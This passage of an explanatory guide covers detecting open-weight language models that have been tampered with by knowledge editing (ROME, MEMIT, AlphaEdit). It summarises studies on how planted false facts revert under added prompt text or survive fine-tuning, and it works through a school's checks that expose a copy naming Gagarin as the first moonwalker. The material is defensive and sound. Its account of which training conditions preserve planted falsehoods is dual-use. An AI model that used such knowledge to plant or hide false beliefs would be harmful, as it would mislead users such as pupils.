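Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which an edit made with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted under such a prompt, so these rates don't apply to an edit picked at random. The table does show that the effect occurs with every method and model they tried, including AlphaEdit, whose edits were hard to undo through the weights.

They traced the effect to the early layers, where the added text weakens the new answer as that answer builds up at the subject's name, and to the later layers, where particular parts of the attention bring the original answer back. When they switched those parts off in the ROME-edited Llama3-8B, the probability of the original answer fell from 57% to 36%.

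Test questions should not contain the right answer. A tampered copy that says "Gagarin" when asked who first walked on the moon may still answer correctly when asked "Was Neil Armstrong the first person on the moon?" Multiple-choice questions may have the same effect because they also list the right answer.

The prompts can also help a tester tell whether a wrong answer comes from an edit or from a fact the model never learned. If the copy answers "Gagarin", the tester can repeat the question after a short text about Armstrong. A change to "Armstrong" suggests that the model still stores the old fact, but a model that never learned it might also just repeat a name from the text. The tester can check for this with a text about Buzz Aldrin. A copy that switches to Armstrong but not to Aldrin was probably edited. All of Xie and colleagues' prompts contain the original answer, so this comparison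 still needs testing.

### Whether further training removes an edit

Some users plan to fine-tune the copy anyway and may hope that this will clean it. Cheng and colleagues tested the idea in 254 configurations of model, editing method, number of edits and training method. The further training used reasoning questions or general question answering that had nothing to do with the edited facts. These are the shares of edits that still worked, out of 100 made at once, on the stricter of their two question sets:

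| Model and editing method | Before training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93% | 58% | 22% |

Full fine-tuning removed about three quarters of the edits from Llama 2 and almost none from GPT-J. In one comparison on Llama 2, training only the layers that contained the edits removed more of them than training every layer. Of 100 AlphaEdit edits, 96 worked before training, 98 after training every layer, and 66 after training only the edited layers. Training only the edited layers also lowered the model's score on the tasks it was being trained on, from 82% to 65%.

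Fine-tuning can erase an edit without restoring the truth. One edit moved the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model's answer was London. Another edit, meant to make English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, worked only after fine-tuning. A user who trains a suspect copy should therefore run the fact list after training, even if an earlier run found nothing wrong.

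Fine-tuning also removes single edits, the kind Mithril made, unevenly. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used ROME to edit 50 facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and then trained the model on four kinds of task. About 80% of the facts the model had learned in its original training remained, but fewer of the edited facts did. ROME's edits survived best when the new training data had the same simple form as the edited statements, so a school that fine-tunes a suspect copy on short history facts might preserve the falsehood.

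### What to do when doubt remains

It is usually best to replace the copy with the verified original, quantised if necessary, or with a fine-tune whose maker publishes the training data or the add-on.

If the user has to keep the copy, they can have it answer from documents. A search program finds the relevant passage in a trusted source and adds it to the prompt, and the model answers from that passage. The evidence that such a passage overrides an edited fact is indirect. Xie and colleagues' Wikipedia summaries often brought back the old answer, although they described the answer and did not state the fact itself. Mao and colleagues put false statements in the prompts of unedited models. Llama3-8B then gave the false answer to 60% of direct questions, Mistral-7B to 78% and Qwen2.5-7B to 87%. Text in the prompt can therefore often override what a model has stored, at least in these models.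 A fact edited with ROME may be harder to override, because the edit can make a model more confident in its answer than ordinary training does.

Putting a passage in the prompt helps less when the answer takes several steps. On Llama3-8B, statements in the prompt led to the matching answer on only 30% of such questions. A pupil who asks how one event led to another may therefore get an answer that isn't based on the textbook passage. Displaying the passage next to the answer helps the reader see when they disagree.

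A user can also limit what the copy does. A hidden falsehood about the moon does little harm if the model only suggests improvements to an essay's style, but it could do a lot of harm if the model marks the essay's facts. The user can also have a second, unrelated model check answers as people ask for them, and have a person review any disagreements.

Someone who finds a tampered copy should report it to the hub and to the developer of the original. The report should give the repository's name, the revision, the file's hash, the questions asked, and both models' answers. Keeping the file offline and clearly labelled is also useful, because the hub may delete the page before anyone else has examined the file.

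### A school's history tutor

Suppose a school wants a language model to tutor its history classes. A teacher has found a quantised fine-tune of an open model with eight billion weights, uploaded by an unfamiliar account. Its explanations are patient, and the teachers prefer it to the original model. The times below are rough estimates.

| Check | Effort | What the school finds |
|---|---|---|
| Account, revision, malware scan, chat template, hash | Half an hour | Template matches the developer's; no hash to compare with |
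| Weights against the original's | 16 GB download and half a day for someone who can program | Low-rank changes in many layers, as LoRA leaves; no published add-on to subtract |
| Search for triggers | A day, with a suitable graphics card | Skipped |
| Fact list, written by four teachers | 10 hours in total | 200 facts with five questions each |
| Running the questions on both models | Under 3 hours, unattended | 12 facts wrong in the copy, 9 of them also wrong in the original |
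| Reading the remaining differences | Half an hour | One serious case |

The school doesn't search for triggers because only its pupils and teachers will type into the tutor, which gives an outsider little chance to insert a secret phrase. A common word could still act as a trigger, and the school accepts that risk. It would search for triggers if the tutor also read web pages.

Of the three facts that only the copy gets wrong, two are wrong in just one of five phrasings, which looks like an effect of quantisation. The third is the moon landing. The copy names Gagarin when asked who first walked on the moon, both directly and in a reworded question. But it still describes Armstrong as the first man on the moon when asked about him, and still credits the landing to the United States. It answers "Armstrong" after a short text about Armstrong, but "Gagarin" after one about Aldrin.

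The school rejects the copy because it repeatedly gives wrong answers where the original is right, and nothing in the copy's stated purpose explains why. The school doesn't have to prove that anyone meant harm. A teacher reports the upload, which takes another half hour.

If all the differences had been harmless, the school could have used the copy for the topics on its list, with textbook passages in the prompt and a teacher reading a sample of conversations each week. The tutor should decline questions outside the list, such as one about an unrelated war, or send the pupil to the library.

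Instead, the school downloads the original from the developer's account, checks its hashes and quantises it, which takes someone about an hour. It writes a short instruction asking for patient explanations, and the teachers find the result nearly as good. The checks on the rejected copy took about 15 hours of staff time, so starting from the original would have been much quicker. The model still gets wrong the nine facts that the original gets wrong, so the school adds textbook passages on those first. It keeps the 200 facts and uses them to test any different model that someone proposes, which takes an afternoon.
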